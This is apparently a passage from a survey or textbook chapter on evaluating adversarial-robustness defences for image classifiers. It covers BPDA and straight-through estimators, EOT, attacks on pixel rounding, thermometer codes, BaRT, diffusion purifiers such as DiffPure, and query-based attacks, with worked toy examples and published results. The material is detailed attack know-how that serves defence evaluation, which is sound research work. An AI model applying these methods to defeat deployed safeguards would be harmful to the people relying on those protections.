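Preprocessing that tries to remove perturbations usually leaves the picture looking much the same, so g(x) is close to x. The identity is then a natural stand-in, and using it is called the straight-through estimator. Its derivative is 1 for every pixel, so the attacker skips step 3 and uses the gradient at u as if it were the gradient at x. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), a software toolbox for such attacks, includes a wrapper that takes the preprocessing function and the stand-in and returns a function with the original forward pass and the stand-in's backward pass.

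In the toy classifier, rounding to multiples of 0.25 turns the cat (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.25). The margin is then 0.075, and its gradient with respect to the original input is zero. Using the identity as the stand-in for rounding, the attacker again lowers a, raises b and lowers c. A sign step of 0.15 gives (0.45, 0.55, 0.05). This rounds to (0.5, 0.5, 0), whose margin is −0.05, so the label becomes "dog".

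Only c crossed a rounding threshold, so the changes to a and b had no effect. Lowering c alone by slightly more than 0.075 flips the label. Without rounding, the smallest L∞ change that flips the label was slightly more than 0.1, so rounding made this image easier to attack even though it hid the gradient.

An attack that uses the identity for the backward pass finds an adversarial example here, but not the smallest one, because the identity contains no information about where the thresholds lie. An L2 attack that moves in a straight line along the resulting gradient flips the label at a distance of about 0.258, when a has fallen far enough to round to 0.25. Changing c alone flips the label at a distance of just over 0.075. Each gradient computed this way is only roughly right, and Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

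### Why the forward pass should stay real

An attack that uses the stand-in in both passes may seem simpler, but it can fail against the real pipeline. With the identity as the stand-in, it attacks the classifier as if the preprocessing were absent. On the toy cat, the smallest L2 perturbation against the unrounded classifier leads to roughly (0.467, 0.467, 0.167). The unrounded classifier labels a point just beyond this "dog", but the real pipeline rounds that point to (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), the same values as before the attack, and labels it "cat".

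The attacker can use the real forward pass to check whether the attack has succeeded. It also ensures that the classifier's gradient is computed at the image the classifier receives, which matters because a real network's gradient changes with its input. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and ineffective against another.

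A smooth version of rounding shows why one function can rarely do both jobs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, use this stand-in for rounding to the levels c₁, c₂ and so on:

s(x) = Σₜ cₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|)

It is a weighted average of the levels in which the nearest one counts most. A larger α makes it more like true rounding. For the toy cat's first pixel, 0.6, which really rounds to 0.5, it gives:

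| α | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.587 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |

At α = 10 the slope is useful but the output is wrong. Using this version in both the forward and backward passes would give the toy cat a margin of 0.33 instead of 0.075. Raising α to 1,000 corrects the output, but the slope vanishes. BPDA can take its output from the real rounding and its slope from the version with α = 10.

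The same trick works on differentiable steps with misleading derivatives. In the earlier toy example, leaving the ripple out of the backward pass restores the direction (2, −1, 0.5).

### Reducing the number of levels

Chen, Wu and colleagues used their smooth substitute for rounding to attack ordinarily trained networks that first round each pixel to a few evenly spaced levels. An image with 256 levels has had no extra rounding.

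| Data set and budget | Levels | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 256 | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 256 | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 2 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 256 | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 256 | 94.5% | 27.5% |
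| ImageNet, 1/255 | 8 | 88.1% | 30.8% |

The ImageNet attack took only a single step, so those two figures under attack are probably too high.

Quantizing pixels to two levels does improve robustness on MNIST. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to 0 or 1, and the threshold between the two levels is 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot move a pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 across that threshold, and so can change the quantized values of only the few pixels in between. Chen, Wu and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to prove for individual images that no attack within the budget can succeed. A classifier with a zero gradient can therefore be robust, although the zero gradient is not evidence that it is.

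Colour photographs have pixels at every brightness. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. If the pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 2 can push about 11% of them across a threshold, but each one changes by 36, or 18 times the budget. Choosing the levels to suit the data set did not help much either. Accuracy under attack was 7.6% with 300 colours chosen from the CIFAR-10 training images.

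### Thermometer codes and other transformations

Buckman and co-authors proposed thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is greater than k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They hoped the encoding would make the network respond less linearly to its input. The attack they built for these codes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

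Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry in the backward pass with a ramp:

s(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For a pixel of 0.66, the ramp has a slope of 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the other four. This approximation is crude because it gives the pixel a gradient even though a budget of 0.031 can't move 0.66 past 0.6 or 0.7, and so can't change the pixel's real code. The attack still works because enough other pixels lie near a threshold. It reduced accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

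Buckman and co-authors also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure with the original attack, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50%. The combination did worse because the network had trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

Guo and co-authors proposed five transformations for ImageNet pictures, the best of which had kept accuracy above 60% under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues matched the method to the obstacle:

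| Transformation | What the attack used |
|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | EOT alone |
| Bit-depth reduction | Identity in the backward pass |
| JPEG compression | Identity in the backward pass |
| Dropping random pixels and smoothing over the gaps | BPDA with EOT |
| Quilting | BPDA with EOT |

At the smallest budget Guo and co-authors considered, the classifier's accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0% and every targeted attack succeeded. Quilting is the most surprising case, because it rebuilds the picture from patches of other, clean pictures. But the patches must resemble what they replace for the classifier to recognise the picture, and the attacker could get a usable derivative from that resemblance.

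### When the stand-in is poor

BPDA did much worse on BaRT, the defence that applies many random transformations in a row. Its designers had trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used these networks as stand-ins. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence on Imagenette and compared several sources of derivatives, using the same EOT attack, 40 steps and a budget of 16/255:

| Derivatives in the backward pass | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
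|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-ins for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever available | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Accuracy without an attack was about 88% in both columns. The trained stand-ins worked worse than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. With exact derivatives, the two versions of the classifier are about equally weak, but the stand-ins (first row) made the version without the five non-differentiable transformations look much safer.

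Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons for the failure. The imitating networks were small, and each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it. Such a network cannot reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further than that in a picture 224 pixels wide. Training may also have found a poor solution even for transformations that the network could represent. The networks had also learned from unaltered pictures, but during the attack they received pictures that earlier transformations had changed. Finally, one inaccurate network can spoil the gradient for the whole chain of transformations.

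The experiment did not test these reasons separately. The first seems certain to matter for crops. A crop only selects and moves pixels, so an attack can easily use its exact derivative instead of a stand-in. Sitawarin and colleagues advise designers of random defences to use only differentiable transformations, so that others can evaluate them reliably. Evaluators of existing systems can't choose the transformations, but they can limit stand-ins to the steps that have no usable derivative. On BaRT, this lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points compared with using the identity for every step.

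Differentiating part of the preprocessing exactly does not always improve an attack. ME-Net drops a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the picture by matrix estimation, which fills in a table of numbers by assuming that it has a simple structure. Its designers attacked it by treating the whole procedure as the identity when computing gradients. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this attack left 35% accuracy, and averaging gradients over 40 random masks per step lowered that to 15%. Dropping pixels is multiplication by 0 or 1, so Tramèr and colleagues then differentiated that step exactly and used the identity only for the matrix estimation, but this made the attack slightly less effective.

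They do not explain this result. It may arise because the exact derivative is zero for every dropped pixel, so each random mask provides information about fewer pixels. There was also little room for improvement, since they could not reduce the classifier's accuracy below 10% even without preprocessing. An evaluator should run both versions and keep the stronger one.

ME-Net reports another shortcut, finding a perturbation for the reconstructed image and adding it to the original. This attack was significantly less effective than BPDA, which recomputes the reconstruction at every step.

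### A dithering defence from 2026

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) applies Floyd–Steinberg dithering to images before passing them to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The dithering goes through the image row by row, rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it has not yet reached. The paper's main configuration uses three levels and then blurs the result.

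On photographs from the Pascal VOC data set, this pipeline classified 90.8% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 3/255, the strongest attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0.4%. Under the same attack, the defended network's accuracy was 79.6% when the attack did not account for the defence, and 77.3% when it used a straight-through estimator for the rounding. Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence is resilient to an informed attacker.

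There is good reason to doubt the 77.3%, because the informed attack, as described, rounds the image but leaves out the blur. A blur is a weighted average with an exact derivative. An attacker who omits it wastes much of the perturbation budget on fine patterns that the blur then removes. Blurring without dithering kept 67.4% accuracy under the informed attack, although nothing in that pipeline blocks a gradient.

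The attack also became weaker when it imitated the defence more closely. Rounding to three levels at every step, as the defence does, left accuracy at 89.9%, almost the same as with no attack. The most successful setting rounded to twelve levels, and only half of the time. When the attack rounded at every step, even the undefended network kept 91.6% accuracy. Belousov and colleagues say this is because rounding over-constrains the gradients. That may be right, but it means the optimisation was failing, so the high accuracy is poor evidence that the defence works.

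A more convincing test would run the real dithering and the real blur in the forward pass, then use the blur's exact derivative and the identity for the dithering in the backward pass. This should give a fairly accurate gradient, because dithering preserves local averages. For example, dithering a row of five pixels, each 0.6, to the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, with the whole error passed to the next pixel, gives 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, which still averages 0.6. A blur computes local averages, so adding one after the dithering probably makes the pipeline easier to attack with BPDA.

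### Preprocessing far from the identity

If the identity works because g(x) is close to x, a defender might choose preprocessing that changes the picture a lot. In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) do this by attacking the image themselves before classifying it. They run 13 steps of PGD from a random start to push the image towards the class to which a second, smaller network gives the lowest probability. They allow each pixel to change by up to 0.2, compared with the attacker's limit of 0.031, and train the main classifier on the resulting pictures.

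They measured how far the average transformed picture lay from the input, and compared this with accuracy under a BPDA attack that used the identity:

| Second network | Distance from the input | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.005 | 30.6% |
| Trained for 2 epochs | 0.036 | 40.0% |
| Trained for 5 epochs | 0.067 | 46.4% |
| Trained for 20 epochs | 0.136 | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.272 | 80.5% |

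Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was between 82% and 83% in all these cases, so the identity became almost useless as a stand-in for the transformation. A trained stand-in did no better. It imitated the transformation well on its training images but badly on new ones, and the attack using it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

However, whether a stand-in works depends on how closely its derivatives match those of the preprocessing step, not on how far the step moves the image from the input. A step that adds 0.3 to every pixel changes the image a lot, but the identity still has exactly the right derivative. For a step that turns the image into its negative, 1 − x, the identity's derivative has the wrong sign at every pixel, but the attacker only has to use −1 in place of 1. The table shows that one particular stand-in stops working, but not whether the attacker could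 find a better one.

Xiao and Zheng tried several other attacks and reported a worst-case accuracy of 78.1%, under an attack that transferred images from a separate network. In their own comparison on an ordinary adversarially trained network, the transfer attack and two query attacks left accuracy between 72% and 78%, while PGD with true gradients reduced it to 42.7%. The same three attacks could therefore easily miss a large weakness in the new defence.

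In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) propose that preprocessing should preserve the classifier's labels, change the picture substantially, be random, and be non-differentiable. They combine a compression method with either random resizing and padding or a random distortion that drops and moves pixels. They report that targeted attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT.

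The attack on quilting had already combined EOT with a substitute derivative, contrary to the recipe's premise that non-differentiable preprocessing defeats EOT. Some of the added difficulty also comes from differentiable steps. Once the random values are fixed, resizing, dropping and moving pixels are linear operations on the image, so an attacker can differentiate them exactly and approximate only the compression with the identity, as in the strongest attack on BaRT. Using the identity for the whole procedure ignores where the pixels have moved, so it sends derivatives back to the wrong positions.

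The figures for both defences come from their designers' own attacks, so the claims have been neither confirmed nor refuted. A persuasive test would need a differentiable stand-in built for the particular transformation.

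## Purification by long or repeated computation

Some purifiers are differentiable in principle, but their gradient is hard to compute or use. A generative model trained on ordinary images rebuilds the input image over many small steps, and the classifier receives only the result, so backpropagation has to pass through every step.

### Products of many derivatives

A simple purifier shows the difficulty. It gives every image u an energy E(u), which is low for ordinary pictures, and repeatedly moves the image downhill:

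u ← u − 0.1 · ∇E(u)

In a direction where E has curvature h, each step multiplies a small change to the image by 1 − 0.1h. In a valley with h = 1, the factor is 0.9, and 100 steps shrink the change to about 0.00003 of its original size. On a ridge between two valleys, with h = −1, the factor is 1.1, and 100 steps make the change about 14,000 times larger.

Both numbers are correct. The purifier erases differences within a valley, and on a ridge a tiny push determines which valley the picture ends up in. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so shrinking the whole gradient evenly does no harm until the numbers underflow. The problem is mixing the two scales. Two contributions to the same pixel's derivative can differ in scale by a factor of 5 × 10⁸, and 32-bit numbers hold only about seven digits, so the smaller contribution is lost. The larger one is accurate only over a distance much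 shorter than a PGD step.

### Recomputing instead of storing

If each step runs a deep network, the intermediate results stored for the backward pass soon fill the memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried ordinary backpropagation through a purifier that takes 1,500 steps. With a single CIFAR-10 image, the graphics card ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

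Checkpointing saves memory at the price of extra computation. For a purifier with 100 steps, the attacker can divide them into 10 segments of 10:

1. Run all 100 steps forward, saving only the image at the start of each segment.
2. Return to the start of the last segment and rerun its 10 steps, this time keeping every intermediate result.
3. Backpropagate through those 10 steps, keep the gradient, and free the memory.
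4. Do the same for the segment before, until the gradient reaches the input.

Memory never holds more than 10 saved images and the full record of 10 steps. This is about 20 steps' worth of data instead of 100, and it requires roughly one extra forward pass. With T steps and k segments, the total is k + T/k, which is smallest when k is the square root of T. For 1,500 steps, the minimum is about 77.

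This count is pessimistic for image purifiers, because a saved image is much smaller than a network's intermediate results. A hundred CIFAR-10 images take up about 1.2 megabytes. Du and colleagues therefore save the image after every step and recompute the intermediate results one step at a time. Their memory use stayed constant up to 1,500 steps, and the computing time roughly doubled. Checkpointing gives the exact gradient, apart from rounding, provided the second run repeats the first exactly, including its random noise.

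### Searching where the purifier changes nothing

PixelDefend, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, searches for the most probable image within a small distance of the input, using a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. They dismissed attacks through the whole procedure because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%.

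Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture of a handwritten digit. To classify an image x, it searches by gradient descent for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, and then classifies G(z). Its designers attacked it by backpropagating through this search, but they fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the distortion. An attacker with no limit could have submitted a picture of another digit, so the gradient was clearly failing to guide the attack.

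Athalye and colleagues got round the search with a change of variables, or reparameterisation. They write the adversarial image as h(z), where h produces only images that the purifier g leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z), so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The purifier drops out of the chain rule, and the attacker needs only the derivatives of the classifier f and of h.

Suppose a purifier adjusts every image until b = 1 − a and c = 0.2. The toy cat (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) already meets both conditions, as does every image of the form (z, 1 − z, 0.2). The margin of such an image is 3z − 1.45. Lowering z from 0.6 to 0.48 makes the margin −0.01, so the label becomes "dog" regardless of the purifier's derivatives. An attack restricted to these images has to move a pixel by nearly 0.12, while slightly more than 0.1 was enough without the purifier.

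For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, and the attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. It found an adversarial example for every image, with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. These images would fool a purifier that always found the closest G(z). The real search is imperfect and moves them, which was enough to spoil the attack. BPDA worked better on the real system but still left 55% accuracy. This was the one defence in the 2018 study that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly.

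### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. DiffPure, which Nie and co-authors proposed in 2022, uses one as a purifier. It first adds noise to the input x:

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ε is standard normal noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noising continues. The model then removes the noise a little at a time:

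x_{t−1} = (x_t − k_t · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t · z

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, z is fresh noise, and k_t, α_t and σ_t are fixed numbers. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 such steps. At that setting ᾱ is about 0.90, so the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale. The noise is about five times as large, and the hope is that it drowns the perturbation but leaves enough of the picture for the model to rebuild.

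Attackers have used three routes to the gradient, besides skipping the purifier with BPDA:

- The adjoint method treats the steps as an approximation to a continuous process and solves a second differential equation, backwards in time, for the gradient. It needs little memory because it recovers the earlier images by running the process in reverse.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example 10 instead of 100. Ordinary backpropagation can then cope.
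- Full backpropagation with checkpointing follows the steps that the defence really takes.

The adjoint method is exact only if the steps are infinitely small. Suppose each forward step multiplies a value by 0.9, as in the valley above. The reverse solver applies the same rule with the sign changed and multiplies by 1.1, but undoing the step would take a factor of 1/0.9. After 100 steps in each direction, the value is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its original value, so the solver computes derivatives for an image that the purifier never produced.

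### The first re-evaluations

The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method and reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) backpropagated directly through the purifier, or through a shortened surrogate when memory ran out. Its standard attack used 200 PGD steps with 20 random purifications per step.

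| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% (adjoint) | 46.8% |
| GDMP, which steers each denoising step towards the input | 75.6% (BPDA) | 24.1% |
| ADP, a related purifier | 66.9% (BPDA) | 33.5% |
| DISCO, which does not use diffusion | 47.2% (BPDA) | 0% |

They also tested SODEF, a defence that solves a differential equation inside the classifier. Without SODEF, the classifier had 53.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF seemed to help when the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method, as accuracy was 57.8%. But accuracy was only 49.3% when the attack used direct backpropagation, so SODEF had actually made the classifier weaker.

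Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, used a form of checkpointing and added a second term to the loss, because the cross-entropy gradient has to travel the whole length of the purifier:

L = L_cls + λ · E[w(t) · d(x_t, x′_t)]

L_cls is the usual classification loss, and λ and w(t) are weights. The distance d compares the noised input x_t with the partly denoised image x′_t at the same noise level. Pushing x_t and x′_t apart leads the model to reconstruct the wrong image, and gradients that start partway through denoising have a shorter path to the input. This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%, compared with 70.6% under the adjoint attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50 classifier, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 28.1%.

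The extra term probably accounts for little of this, since Lee and Kim had reached 46.8% without it. Du and colleagues also point out that the attack still relied on the adjoint method for DiffPure's type of model. They tested each of the attack's finished images on 50 new purifications and measured 61.6% accuracy.

### When purifications disagree

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to EOT itself. They argue that different random purifications of one image can have different weaknesses, and that averaging their gradients then cancels useful directions.

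Let r be the strength of a perturbation pattern, between −1 and 1. Suppose six in ten purifications have the loss −(r − 1)² and lead to a wrong label when r is above 0.5. The other four have the loss −(r + 1)² and lead to a wrong label when r is below −0.5. The average loss is highest at r = 0.2, where all ten purifications still lead to the right label. An attacker who ignored the smaller group would choose r = 1 and succeed 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two groups whose losses each have a single, well-curved peak, provided the peaks are far enough apart.

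The example depends on losses that level off at a peak, which cross-entropy need not do. If the two groups instead have margins of 0.5 − r and 0.5 + r, the average cross-entropy rises all the way from r = 0 to r = 1, so plain averaging finds the better attack without help. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether gradients cancel on a real purifier.

Their own attack favours purifications that seem to share a weakness. Each step works like this:

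1. Draw ten purifications and compute the loss and its gradient at each purified picture.
2. Estimate which single change would fool the most of them, using a linear approximation.
3. Give each purification a weight according to how likely that change is to fool it.
4. Average the gradients with these weights, and backpropagate the average through one representative purification instead of all ten.

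The last shortcut makes the gradient slightly worse but cuts the computation time by roughly nine-tenths. Backpropagating through all ten would have lowered average accuracy with DiffPure by a further 3.5 percentage points. Skipping the purifier's derivatives, as BPDA with the identity does, raised accuracy by 27 points.

Wang and colleagues tested 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with ten purifications of each:

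| Defence and attack | Average accuracy | Images correct in all ten purifications |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, no attack | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| DiffPure, PGD with plain averaging | 52.7% | 31.1% |
| DiffPure, selective attack | 42.5% | 22.7% |
| GDMP, no attack | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| GDMP, PGD with plain averaging | 49.4% | 36.9% |
| GDMP, selective attack | 41.6% | 27.5% |

The last column applies the strict rule for an attacker who can resubmit an image, under which nearly a quarter of the images failed with DiffPure even without alteration. The selective attack also gains eight to ten points in the average column, so the objection looked well supported, provided the gradients used for both rows were correct.

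### Errors in the backward pass

They were probably not right. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, blame the apparent robustness of diffusion purification on inaccurate gradients and on tests that purify each finished image only once. They inspected earlier attacks and found several faults in how people had implemented checkpointing:

- A popular solver library stores the time of each step in its own number format. Code that recomputed the times in another format fed the network slightly different values. On a test image, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself at DiffPure's usual 100 steps.
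- GDMP uses the original input to steer every step, which creates additional paths from the pixels to the loss. Earlier attacks left these paths out. At the longest setting tested, the error was more than 10,000 times the size of the gradient they had computed without the fault.
- DiffHammer's code ran the purifier with small steps but backpropagated with steps twice as large, using images saved from the small ones.

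Kassis and colleagues measured each error on a single CIFAR-10 image, so the sizes are only illustrations. The effect on attacks is better documented. With corrected gradients but still only one purification per finished image, accuracy with DiffPure was 48.1%, compared with 62.1% in an earlier full-gradient evaluation. They then ran several attacks on 256 images, with ten purifications at each step:

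| Attack | DiffPure, no error in ten | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, no error in ten | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| Full gradient, plain averaging | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| With DiffAttack's extra loss | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| With DiffHammer's selection | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

The "no error in ten" columns use a strict criterion. The attack checks ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error, so one unlucky purification out of as many as 1,000 is enough for an image to count as a failure.

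Kassis and colleagues conclude that neither the extra loss nor the selection helps once the gradients are correct. That seems fair for the extra loss but a little hasty for the selection, which lowered accuracy on DiffPure from 17.2% to 10.2%. They attribute this difference of 18 images to random variation. A majority vote is also the wrong way to judge an attack that looks for the largest group of purifications with a shared weakness, because that group may contain fewer than half of them. Still, the selection brought no gain on GDMP under either rule. Gradients may cancel each other, but faulty gradients did more to make these defences look strong.

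Their paper also includes a theorem, which describes an adaptive attack as reshaping the purifier's weights until the purifier generates adversarial images. This is figurative, because the weights stay fixed throughout. The proof shows that averaging backpropagated gradients estimates the gradient of the expected misclassification probability, by the same exchange of gradient and expectation that justifies EOT. This explains why attacking the purifier along with the classifier requires no special trick, but not how successful such an attack will be.

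Omitting the derivatives through the steering mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer. Without those derivatives, an attack gets no gradient with respect to the input pixels. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.7% accuracy under attack. When the missing derivatives were restored, accuracy by majority vote was 25.8%.

Kassis and colleagues also used an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. It reduced the accuracy of every defence they tested to 3.1% or less under a majority vote. The attack limits a measure of perceived similarity instead of the change per pixel, so its results are not directly comparable with those for a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

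### What an attack with the identity can show

*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a new purifier, uses the strict test, with checkpointed full gradients and many random draws. It measured 45.8% for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, and 41.2% with a different sampling rule. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports better robustness than existing purifiers in a comparison using 20 steps of BPDA. It acknowledges that the gradient is approximate and uses up to 200 steps to compensate.

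More steps do not correct a wrong direction. Du and colleagues ran PGD on DiffPure with several sources of gradients, used 20 draws per step, and judged each finished image by 50 new purifications:

| Source of the gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Adjoint method (smaller sample of images) | 91.7% |
| BPDA | 86.1% |
| Surrogate process | 50.6% |
| Full backpropagation | 41.8% |

Accuracy without an attack was about 93%, except in the surrogate test, where it was 87%. The adjoint method was also slow, taking 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for full backpropagation and about four for the surrogate. An evaluator short of computing time therefore loses fairly little by using the surrogate, but almost everything by using either of the other two.

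A successful BPDA attack proves that the images it finds are adversarial, as it did with PixelDefend, but a failed one is very little evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust. BPDA results are also unreliable for ranking purifiers. In Lee and Kim's tests, GDMP had higher robust accuracy than ADP under BPDA (75.6% against 66.9%) but lower robust accuracy under direct gradients (24.1% against 33.5%). The comparison in *PurSAMERE* has the same weakness.

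For DiffPure at 8/255, the better evaluations now agree fairly closely. Robust accuracy was between 41% and 48% in Lee and Kim, ADBM, Du and colleagues, and Kassis and colleagues' single-purification test, although they used different images. DiffPure is therefore clearly more robust than an undefended network, but no more robust than adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained classifier had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. With DiffPure in front of it, the average was between 52% and 54%, depending on the attack.

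Newer purifiers can depend on the image in ways that even full backpropagation misses. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose the amount of noise separately for each image, adding more when the image looks further from clean data. They report gains both with and without an attack. The amount of noise is a whole number of steps, so backpropagation finds zero gradient through this choice, as it does with rounding, even though a larger perturbation could make the defence add less noise. An adaptive attack should try a smooth approximation of the choice.

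### When the exact gradient is the identity

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu's defence, which averages 150 draws, is a noisy version of the downhill purifier described at the start of this section. Each of its 1,500 steps subtracts a multiple of the gradient of a network's energy, so backpropagating through a step requires second derivatives of that network.

The original network uses Leaky ReLU, which has one constant slope for positive inputs and a smaller one for negative inputs. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the exact derivative of every purification step is the identity, and full backpropagation gives the same gradient as BPDA.

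The computed derivative can be badly misleading. For example, a purifier that reduces the energy |u| of a single number u might move u by 0.1 towards zero at each step. After 20 steps, every starting point between −1 and 1 has ended up within 0.1 of zero. Yet the computed derivative is 1 throughout, as if the purifier preserved every difference between starting points. The points are brought together entirely by the jumps in the slope at zero, which the computed derivative doesn't account for.

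Du and colleagues retrained the model with a smooth activation function, which gives useful second derivatives. This version had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.1% under an attack using the full gradient. They confirmed that the original had about 53.5% accuracy under the old kind of attack. The result makes the original's robustness very doubtful but doesn't disprove it, because the two networks differ. A more direct test would run the original network in the forward pass and use the smooth activation only in the backward pass.

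Even with exact gradients, an attack can miss perturbations that would work. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies purifiers for the full-size web pages that AI agents look at. Its attack backpropagates exactly through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. On 20 pages, the paper extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart with another version of PGD. Accuracy fell by a further 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the shorter attack had overstated the second purifier's robustness. At a budget of 128/255, which is enough to turn any page a uniform grey, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. Unless lucky guesses account for that accuracy, the attack was still missing perturbations that would have worked.

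## Classifiers that give no gradient at all

Some classifiers are piecewise constant even without preprocessing, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether pixel a is at least 0.55, and gives the same score to every image that reaches the same leaf. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image, so its answer changes only where a different training image becomes the closest. In a network with binary activations, each unit outputs 0 or 1, so the scores stay constant until a unit switches. A zero derivative does not make these classifiers robust. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists decision trees and nearest neighbours among the models that researchers have fooled.

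Other classifiers have perfectly good gradients that the attacker can't reach, because a server returns only scores or only a label. Much the same substitutes serve in both cases:

| Substitute for the gradient | What the attacker needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one pixel at a time | Scores | Many queries, and changes large enough to alter the score |
| Changing all pixels in random directions | Scores | Noisy estimates |
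| Random search | Scores | No signal where the scores stay flat |
| Following the boundary | Labels | Usually thousands of queries |
| Transfer from another model | A similar model with gradients | Targeted examples rarely carry over |
| Integer programming | The complete trees | Computing time on large models |

One example is a forest of three one-question trees. The first votes "cat" if a is at least 0.55, the second if b is at most 0.5, and the third if c is at least 0.05. The score is the number of votes for "cat" minus the number for "dog". The toy cat (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) gets all three votes, so its score is 3, and changing any two votes changes its classification to "dog".

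### Probes that are too small

Finite differences need hundreds of thousands of queries per gradient on a full-size photograph, and with a small probe they give no useful gradient here. Changing any pixel of the toy cat by 0.001 changes none of the three votes, so every estimated derivative is zero.

A wider probe, which moves each pixel by 0.12 in both directions and divides the difference in score by 0.24, gives estimates of about 8.3 for a, −8.3 for b and 0 for c. A sign step of 0.12 then lowers a to 0.48 and raises b to 0.52, and the forest classifies the image as "dog". Probing in only one direction can miss a threshold. For example, raising a changes no vote.

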